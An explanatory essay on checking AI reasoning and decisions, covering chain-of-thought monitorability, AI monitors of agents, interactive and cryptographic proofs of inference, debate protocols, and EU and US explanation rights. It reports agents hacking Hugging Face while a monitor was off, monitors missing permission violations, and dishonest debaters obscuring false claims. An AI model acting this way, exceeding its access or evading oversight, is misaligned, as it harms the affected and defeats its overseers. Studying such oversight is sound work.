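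Latent reasoning also removes the limit on unwritten steps. Without readable tokens between passes, the depths of the passes add up, so a thousand vector steps in the 60-layer example would have a depth of 5.16 million instead of 5,160. If a model also stores vectors as a memory and reads them in later conversations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't give any limit based on the model's size and the length of the text.

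A developer can save the vectors from latent reasoning as easily as written reasoning, but interpreting them takes methods such as those used to trace Haiku's features, which are far more work than reading text.

A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It passes its vectors through the same layers several times before choosing a token, which multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A looped model is not necessarily deeper than an ordinary one, since two loops through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but developers can easily add loops.

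On 1 September, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make the model reveal less of its thinking. Later reports described the design as a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that the news, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

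Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. They reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October and found no leading model confirmed to use latent reasoning. Astra still writes a chain of thought. The evidence is limited because it consists mostly of companies' statements about their own secret designs, so Davies and Bearman recommend giving qualified outsiders access to the designs and the raw reasoning.

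### Records longer than their readers' time

An AI agent that works for hours produces a longer record but doesn't gain opaque depth, as long as it keeps reasoning in text. Sheffield and colleagues calculate the same depth for a whole run as for a single token, even if the agent replaces old text with written summaries or exchanges messages with other agents.

For one test, OpenAI chose maths problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. At three quarters of a word per token and 240 words a minute, a person would need an hour and forty minutes to read the longest solutions. A text of 256,000 tokens, the length used in the DiffusionGemma calculations, would take more than thirteen hours. An agent that summarises its work and continues from the summary can produce many times that much text, much of it code and program output, which people read more slowly than prose.

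Companies also have many runs to read. OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks based on its employees' work. Even if each task produced only 10,000 tokens, a person would need about fourteen years of full-time work to read one model's transcripts. OpenAI therefore uses models to monitor agents that work with tools and alerts people to the most serious cases. It says this monitoring takes significant compute.

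These monitors do substantially better with the agent's reasoning than with its actions alone, and longer reasoning generally helps because it contains more evidence. But long records also cause mistakes. In a test of whether agents asked for permission before certain actions, the monitor missed two violations by GPT-5.6 Sol because, over long stretches of reasoning, it lost track of details such as whether the user gave approval before or after the agent ran the code. In a coding test, the monitor raised false alarms because GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning described suspicious shortcuts, including some that the agent later undid. A faithful record includes abandoned plans, and a reader has to notice that they were abandoned.

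People judge single cases better, at least when they have time. OpenAI's researchers read the permission transcripts in which the monitor seemed to have missed something about Astra, and found that most of the apparent misses were flaws in the test. For instance, the monitor and the program that graded it sometimes classified different actions as requiring permission. These few examples don't show how often people or models overlook errors in long transcripts.

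Outside readers often get a summary instead of the reasoning. In the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, where a reader would need them most. The institute also had preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible late in a long task. A summary saves time, but a reader can't tell what it leaves out without reading the full text.

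Some records go unread even when a machine could read them. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its system for monitoring chains of thought, which wasn't running at the time, would probably have caught them.

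## Checking a long computation by reading a small part of it

A monitor that reads an AI agent's whole record has more work to do as the record grows. But since the 1980s, computer scientists have found ways to confirm the result of a computation that is too long to trace. These methods don't follow the computation's steps, and they take far less work than repeating it.

### Questioning a powerful prover

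In an interactive proof, a weak computer (the verifier) questions a powerful one (the prover), whose answers may be false. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2022) gives the example of a mobile phone monitoring an untrusted supercomputer. The verifier chooses its questions at random, which leaves a tiny chance that it will accept a false claim.

Many of these methods rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree d have the same value at no more than d points. If a verifier picks a point at random from an enormous range, the two polynomials will almost certainly have different values there.

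The sum-check protocol uses this fact to check a long sum. Thaler's example is the polynomial 2x³ + xz + yz, added up over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The eight values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the total is 12. The prover claims this total and then has to defend it in three rounds, one for each variable:

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Verifier's random choice | Value there |
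|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | x = 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + y | 34 + 35 = 69 | y = 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5z | 16 + 21 = 37 | z = 6 | 46 |

The first polynomial is the sum of the original over the four combinations of y and z, with x left as a variable. Its values at 0 and 1 must add up to the claimed total. The verifier then picks a random x, here 2, and the prover has to defend the polynomial's value there, 69, in the same way. After the third round, the verifier evaluates the original polynomial once, at the three numbers it has chosen, and gets 2 × 2³ + 2 × 6 + 3 × 6 = 46, as the prover claimed.

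Suppose the prover claims a total of 13 instead. The true first polynomial adds up to 12, so the prover has to send a different one:

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier adds the values at 0 and 1 | Verifier's random choice | Value there | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 | 1 + 12 = 13 | x = 2 | 71 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + 3y | 34 + 37 = 71 | y = 3 | 43 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 11z | 16 + 27 = 43 | z = 6 | 82 | 46 |

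Each line looks consistent with the one before, but the verifier calculates 46, not 82, and rejects the claim. The prover would have escaped detection if the first random choice had been x = 0, where the false and true polynomials both equal 1, because it could have answered honestly from then on.

In practice the verifier chooses from a finite set of numbers, such as the remainders after division by a large prime. For a polynomial with v variables and degree at most d in each, the verifier accepts a false total with probability at most v × d divided by the size of that set. Here v and d are both 3. With a set of 2^128 numbers, a typical size, the probability is below 3 × 10^−38. This bound holds for any prover that can't predict the verifier's choices.

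Eight terms are easy to add directly, but each extra variable doubles the number of terms and adds only one round. A sum over thirty variables has about a billion terms. The prover still has to work through them all, while the verifier needs only thirty rounds and one calculation of its own.

A polynomial can also express a yes-or-no rule. "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The imaginary bank's four-input rule becomes customer × clean record + (1 − customer) × job × savings, which is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Summing this polynomial over all sixteen possible applicants gives 6, the number who get a loan. Counting a network's approvals is hard in general, but a prover that had done the counting could convince an auditor of the exact number.

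### What the theorems of the early 1990s established

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised the sum-check protocol, and Adi Shamir extended their result to every problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. The verifier needs only polynomial time, although the computation may take exponentially many steps. The theorem also implies that interactive proofs can't establish anything that would need more than polynomial memory to compute.

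Whether a program halts on a machine with one kilobyte of memory is a question of this type. Answering it by brute force could take around 10^2466 steps, yet a verifier's work would grow only polynomially with the machine's memory. But unless the program has a shortcut, no physical computer could act as the prover and work out the answers that the verifier needs.

A second theorem, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, concerns written proofs. Lean's kernel goes through every step of a proof because a random sample could easily miss an error. If one line in 17 million is wrong, a reader who checks a hundred random lines has about one chance in 170,000 of finding it. The PCP theorem shows that anyone who has a complete formal proof can rewrite it in a somewhat redundant form that can be checked by reading a few random places. The number of places doesn't depend on the proof's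 length.

The rewriting works by spreading every error across the proof. If a polynomial of degree 100 is written out as its values at a million points, changing a single coefficient changes at least 999,900 of them, so a reader who checks one random value will almost certainly notice. Further spot checks test whether the written values have the required form. If each round of checking catches a false proof half the time, the chance that it survives forty rounds is less than one in a trillion.

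Practical systems combine these ideas with cryptography. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of all its data, so that it can't change the data after seeing which parts the verifier will check. It can then calculate the verifier's "random" questions from the fingerprints of its own earlier messages, so the proof becomes a single file that can be checked without further exchanges. The guarantee is slightly weaker because false proofs may exist, but finding one would take an unrealistic amount of computing power.

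### Proving what a language model computed

Someone who pays for answers from a large language model can't see which model produced them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions that a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the text in transit. With a cryptographic proof, the provider commits to a model's weights once and then proves that each answer came from those weights.

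Neural networks suit the sum-check protocol because they consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that provers handle the remaining operations by showing that each pair of input and output appears in a table fixed in advance. Xia and colleagues and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, report these speeds and sizes, all on a single graphics processor:

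| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | a 13B model | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable's system | Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 53 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which a token uses 16 billion | 111 | 19 MB |

The systems prove different things. FlashProve, Anthropic's prototype, hides the weights, and by default each proof covers only the one token that follows a window of 1,024 tokens. Sable's proofs cover a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and the decision to stop, but they leak information about the weights, so they are meant for open models.

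Checking a proof takes much less computation than producing one. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to produce a proof for 4,096 tokens, and one ordinary processor core can check it in 19 seconds. The model performs roughly 260 trillion operations on those tokens. A core running 100 billion operations a second would take about three quarters of an hour to repeat them, and would also need the model's weights.

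Solberg found that producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve. One reason is that graphics processors are built for low-precision arithmetic, whereas proofs need exact arithmetic on large whole numbers. Another is that a proof has to account for every intermediate value, and for a text of 16,384 tokens Sable's prover handles about 600 billion of them. They don't fit into memory, so the prover goes through the model one layer at a time and recomputes the values it has no room to keep, much as a programmer replays a run from a checkpoint.

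Exactness also slightly changes the model's behavior, because these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A provider can serve the whole-number version and accept the loss of quality, but if it serves the original, the proof is about a different model from the one that produced the answer. None of the four vendors reviewed in *Beyond Training* (2026) offered such proofs as a product in September 2026.

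### Checking only a sample

A provider can avoid most of the work of proving a computation by proving only part of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the activations of all the model's neurons. The client picks a random output neuron and checks that its value follows from the values of the neurons feeding into it. The client then picks one of those neurons at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

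The server's part takes milliseconds. The client has to follow a whole path because differences between two models tend to show up only in late layers, so checking one random neuron would often miss a swapped model. In the experiments, the test always detected a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. This is good evidence that the test works against a provider that quietly swaps models, but it doesn't rule out that a forger could beat the test by inventing better ways to fake the activations.

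Without the redundancy of a rewritten proof, samples miss small errors. Song proposes checking random blocks of the model's ordinary floating-point computation, which avoids replacing it with whole-number arithmetic. At the default setting, 315 samples are enough to catch a provider that skips at least half of the work in one of the sampled categories. A provider that skips slightly less than half may pass every time. Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the resources per proof. This tradeoff is reasonable for catching a provider that saves money by skipping work throughout the computation, but poor for catching a single altered word.

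### Running the model again

An auditor who has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed can run the model again. This takes about as much computation as the original run, or a fiftieth of what a Sable proof takes. On the right graphics processor, Sable's model takes about two seconds for 4,096 tokens, so re-running it can even be faster than checking the proof. An ordinary customer can't do this if the company keeps the weights and part of the prompt secret.

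Re-running also requires that the same input produces the same output, and language models often fail to meet this condition even when they always choose the most likely token. This happens because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. If two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model ranks higher, and every later token may then change too.

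A language model can give different outputs for the same input mainly because the load on its server varies, as the company Thinking Machines Lab showed in September 2025. The server handles many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the software groups its additions differently for different batch sizes. Simon Willison's blog post *11th September 2025* quotes this explanation. Many programmers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but a typical pass through a language model avoids operations that depend on which processor finishes first.

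Each run is deterministic, but one of its inputs is the number of other requests sent at the same moment, which a record of the prompt, the weights and the seed omits. Software can remove this dependence by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs before this change and one afterwards. It puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%, which is small compared with that of a cryptographic proof.

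Once runs are repeatable, a judge can settle a dispute between two servers without repeating either run. The servers compare their configurations at the halfway point. If the configurations match, the disagreement arose in the second half, and otherwise it arose in the first. The servers then divide that half in the same way, and so on. About 37 comparisons narrow a dispute over 140 billion operations to a single operation, which the judge can carry out. Anchuri and colleagues describe a protocol of this type for neural networks. It identifies the correct answer if at least one server is honest.

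### Debates with a human judge

Debate between AI systems applies the same idea to questions that need human judgement. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems whose work is too complex for people to check in full. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change, and a second system, the critic, looks for faults in it. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the installed version is different. The judge can then look up which version is installed and decide the debate without understanding the rest of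 the program.

This works if the critic can find the faulty step. Two servers can always find it because each has the whole computation. In other cases, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into parts so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can tell where. Barnes and Christiano described this in *Debate update* after running debates between people, and called it the obfuscated arguments problem.

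For example, suppose x is the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each, and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can use a fast test to see that the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. To win, the critic has to point to a range that does contain one. Nobody knows a fast way to do that, and the security of some widely used encryption depends on its difficulty. If the critic guesses at random, they will probably pick a range that contains no factor.

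One remedy is to make the first debater write out an argument so complete that a person could judge any part of it, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be too long even for an AI system to produce. Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into parts as before. The estimator, Bob, only states how likely the parts are to be true, separately and together, so he doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then pick a part and say whether Bob's figure for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A human judge decides the last and smallest question. Alice's rewards depend on how wrong Bob's figures turn out to be, and she gets them only if she was right about whether the figures were too high or too low.

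Suppose Alice has divided a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can consistently say that the whole claim is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Alice can't exploit the flaw because she can't find it. If she picks a part at random, it is probably true, and Bob's figure was off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that part the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to one point.

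But Bob could give the same figures for a true claim. If all ten parts are true and the claim needs every one of them, a 10% doubt about each can make the whole claim look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove that an honest Alice can win only under two assumptions. She must know the correct answer to every part, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts never add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. They measure instability with a number, ρ. If each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing.

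The paper's example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, a quarter of those would have to be flawed to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. An argument that depends on every one of its 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. Stability serves a similar purpose to the redundancy in a spot-checkable proof, because both prevent one small error from deciding the outcome unnoticed.

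The other half of the theorem does not require stability. Bob can on average keep a dishonest Alice's reward low with computing power not much greater than hers. How much more he needs depends on the number of rounds and the number of parts in each. Each additional part per round multiplies his work by eight, so Alice can use only a few parts at a time. Repeatedly halving a million-step computation down to single steps takes twenty rounds, and ρ is 2 in each round because both halves have to be correct. By the theorem's formulas, an honest Alice is then guaranteed a reward of only about one in two million. Making Bob accurate enough to protect such a small difference multiplies his work by more than four trillion, so reading all million steps would take less work.

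The protocol is therefore better suited to conclusions with plenty of overlapping evidence than to long chains of reasoning. It also assumes that the judge answers the final small questions correctly, which is easier to accept when the question is about a library's version number than when it is a moral one. An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. The July 2026 version corrects the mistake.

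### A proof that the rule was followed

A cryptographic proof of a model's output shows that a stated program, applied to a stated input, gives that output. If the bank in the earlier example mistakenly recorded an applicant's job as a 0, it could still prove that it had calculated the refusal correctly. The proof would also be valid if the rule were unfair, and it would not contain a reason for the refusal that the applicant could understand.

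Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, argue that such proofs nevertheless provide much of what people need to hold an institution to account. They discuss the use of computers to make decisions such as approving loans, selecting taxpayers for an audit and granting visas. They start from a property they call procedural regularity, which a 2016 summary of the article on the blog Balkinization defines as making decisions "under a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". An agency could publish a commitment to its rule in advance and later prove that each decision followed from it, without revealing the rule or anyone's private data.

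Publishing the program, which people often demand instead, wouldn't achieve this by itself, because a reader of the code can't tell whether the agency used it. Anchuri and colleagues mention fairwashing, in which a company uses a biased model for its customers and an unbiased one for its auditors. With a commitment, the auditors know they are examining the rule that applied to everyone. Kroll and colleagues therefore treat procedural regularity as a basis for investigating discrimination, not as a substitute. An LSE blog post adds that this can make a computer's decisions much easier to review than those of officials. The officials may sincerely believe they treated everyone alike, but they can't prove it in this way.

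One objection is that proving a rule was applied consistently is not enough when the decision greatly affects someone. Niskanen Center's *whither algorithmic accountability* recommends both procedural regularity and as much explanation as possible for highly consequential decisions. It adds that a complicated algorithm is harder to explain but not necessarily harder to verify. A refused applicant who receives only a proof knows that the bank applied the same rule to them as to everyone else, but not which fact to dispute or what to change before applying again.

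The objection becomes stronger when the rule is a large neural network. People can read a rule in a statute, predict what it requires and object before it affects them. A commitment to billions of weights prevents the bank from changing the rule later, but it doesn't let anyone read, predict or object to the rule in this way. Procedural regularity is most useful in cases like a visa lottery, where everyone understands the rule and people mainly suspect that officials might not follow it.

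## A refused phone contract and the legal right to an explanation

European data protection law entitles some refused applicants to an explanation they can use to dispute the decision, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what form that explanation must take. The case began when an applicant was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract.

### Good credit on paper

In the case behind the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused to give a customer, referred to as CK, a contract or to extend one because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

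The agency had told CK her score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It argued that the rest was a trade secret. The score indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she couldn't pay even €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. That ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had already explained enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out exactly what the agency owed her. The expert's list included:

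- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

With these, a patient reader could recalculate the score. The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency had told her the truth. In February 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required the agency to disclose this much.

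### Why a full trace is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA, that a credit agency itself makes such a decision if another company relies heavily on its score. An agency therefore can't send a customer back to the phone company for an explanation.

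Lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, since the word appears only in its non-binding preamble. The Court held that the right exists, because people have to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The agency must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data.

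The Court then held that a company can't satisfy the duty merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the decision in detail, because neither is "a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation". An agency that sent CK only a complete and accurate trace would still be breaking the law. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it.

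The Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Suppose the imaginary bank from the earlier sections refuses an applicant who has a job and a clean payment record, but has no savings and isn't already a customer. Running the network four more times, with one input changed each time, shows that either having savings or already being a customer would have secured the loan. The bank could truthfully mention only the savings. The applicant would then never learn that the bank lends to existing customers with clean records even if they have no savings, a practice the applicant might have wanted to challenge.

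### Trade secrets and who does the checking

As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that EU law doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see.

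This arrangement is sensible because the customer gets a short account, and an official with access to the formula can check whether it is true. The Court did not adopt the expert's view that CK herself must receive enough information to verify the explanation, but it required the agency to explain how the real assessment had differed from the "equal weighting" one.

The weakness is that officials are short of time too. The City of Vienna had accepted "equal weighting" as a sufficient answer, and CK noticed a problem only because the reported score contradicted the refusal. If the agency had invented an explanation that fitted the refusal, she would have had no reason to doubt it. A cryptographic proof could show an authority which formula the agency had used, but someone would still have to compare the formula with the explanation.

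### Logs that may not last as long as the dispute

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem by requiring records. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk AI systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* requires a company or authority using such a system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. *Article 19*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, sets the same minimum for the system's provider. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

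The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with CK's dispute, in which more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice. A company may keep its logs for longer, and one that expects a lawsuit would be unwise to delete its evidence, but the log may already be gone if a customer complains late.

Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation. A person can ask whoever used a listed high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer who looks at a score and then decides for themselves. It applies only where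 EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

The logging rules should have started to apply to systems like credit scoring in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, citing delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains the amendment, known as the AI Omnibus. As of December 2026 the dates are:

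| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to information about automated decisions | May 2018 |
| AI Act right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| Logging and log retention, for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and log retention, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation kept its original date because it belongs to a different chapter of the Act, but it may be hard to use for now. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to the listed uses until December 2027. Another provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a bank that keeps its present scoring system unchanged could avoid the new right indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply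 by August 2030 even if they are unchanged.

### Four reasons on an American form

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled refused applicants to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a program made the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the American rules also allow for how much a reader can take in.

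In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender can't excuse itself from giving reasons by arguing that its algorithm is too complex to understand. The bureau can withdraw such guidance, as it did with dozens of documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from a statute that only Congress can repeal. The changes to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned discrimination and left that duty unchanged.

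The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, but the lender has some freedom in choosing the main ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Here is a made-up case:

| Factor | Refused applicant | People who just passed | All applicants |
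|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Time in present job | 20 | 28 | 30 |

The applicant's largest gap is 12 points, for credit history, when compared with people who just passed, and 25 points, for debts, when compared with all applicants. With dozens of factors and room for only four reasons, the two methods can produce different lists, both accurate, and an applicant who sees only one may work on the less useful problem. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" in the notice without adding that it was too short.

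A points system scores each input separately, so the lender can compare the points. In a large neural network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the lender needs a method to divide responsibility among them, and different methods can give different answers. The reason the lender gives may be as loosely connected to the computation as many of the reasons people give for their own choices.

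### What agents' records leave out

A full log avoids this problem, since it records what happened instead of a later account of it. But it may still lack what someone needs to hold an organisation to account. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code or changing bookings. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document they recorded whether it clearly described certain functions:

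| Function | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Which tools the agent acts through | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 |
| Limits on what it has authority to do | 17 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker independent of the agent | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The traces mostly help developers to reproduce faults and evaluators to score tasks. A log may record that an agent sent a message, for example, but not which request authorised it to write to that recipient, which policy allowed it, or who can retract the message. The person affected may not be the one who gave the agent its task, and may be unable even to identify the action they want to dispute.

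These counts don't show how often deployed agents lack such controls. Companies may have controls that they don't publish, and appeals have little relevance to a research paper on how well agents use a browser. Only one person coded the documents, and many mentions of review or rollback were too vague to count. Even so, the gap between 37 and 1 is large, and the same pattern appeared in the research papers and the other documents separately.

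The AI Act's logging rule has a similar gap. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the rule doesn't list explaining a decision to the person it affected among their purposes. It requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, a guide for smaller companies from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that many teams offer an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. It recommends recording the reviewer's name, what that person had authority to decide, and what would trigger an intervention.

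Recording everything would be a poor solution because agents' transcripts are already too long for people to read in full, and richer logs would expose more private data to people who don't need it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend giving developers, auditors and affected people different views of the same record, linked by a shared identifier. An affected person might then see only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the responsible organisation and a way to have it corrected. This seems a better use of a reader's time than a longer log, provided somebody can check the short view against the full record.

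### The case for simpler models

The bank could also avoid the conflict between a short reason and a full record by using a model so simple that the short reason is the full record. If the model is written as a flowchart, its decision about the refused applicant consists of three answers: not a customer, has a job, has no savings. These answers are a complete trace that the applicant can read in a few seconds.

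The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models like this for high-stakes decisions and stop trying to explain opaque ones. In her view, any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that simpler models are less accurate, finding that the difference is often negligible when the data comes in meaningful columns, such as age or number of debts. One of her examples is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used and whose formula is secret.

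One reply is that this doesn't hold for every kind of data. Nobody has a three-line rule that analyses an X-ray or a page of text as well as a neural network does, and a patient may reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis. Even where simple models work well, people may not use their simplicity to catch errors. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Seeing a simple model's workings helped people predict its output, but seeing a model's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to look at. A readable rule can also be unfair. The three rules about rearrest treat young men differently from young women, which American law would forbid a lender to do.

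However, the last objection partly supports Rudin, because this kind of unfairness is easier to find and challenge in a three-line model than in a network. Credit scoring also uses the kind of data for which her evidence is strongest. She proposed that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well. A lender would then have to test a simple model first and show that the complex one predicts repayment well enough to justify losing a readable trace. Neither the GDPR ruling nor the American rules require this test. They let a company choose a model that is hard to explain, but still require it to explain the result.
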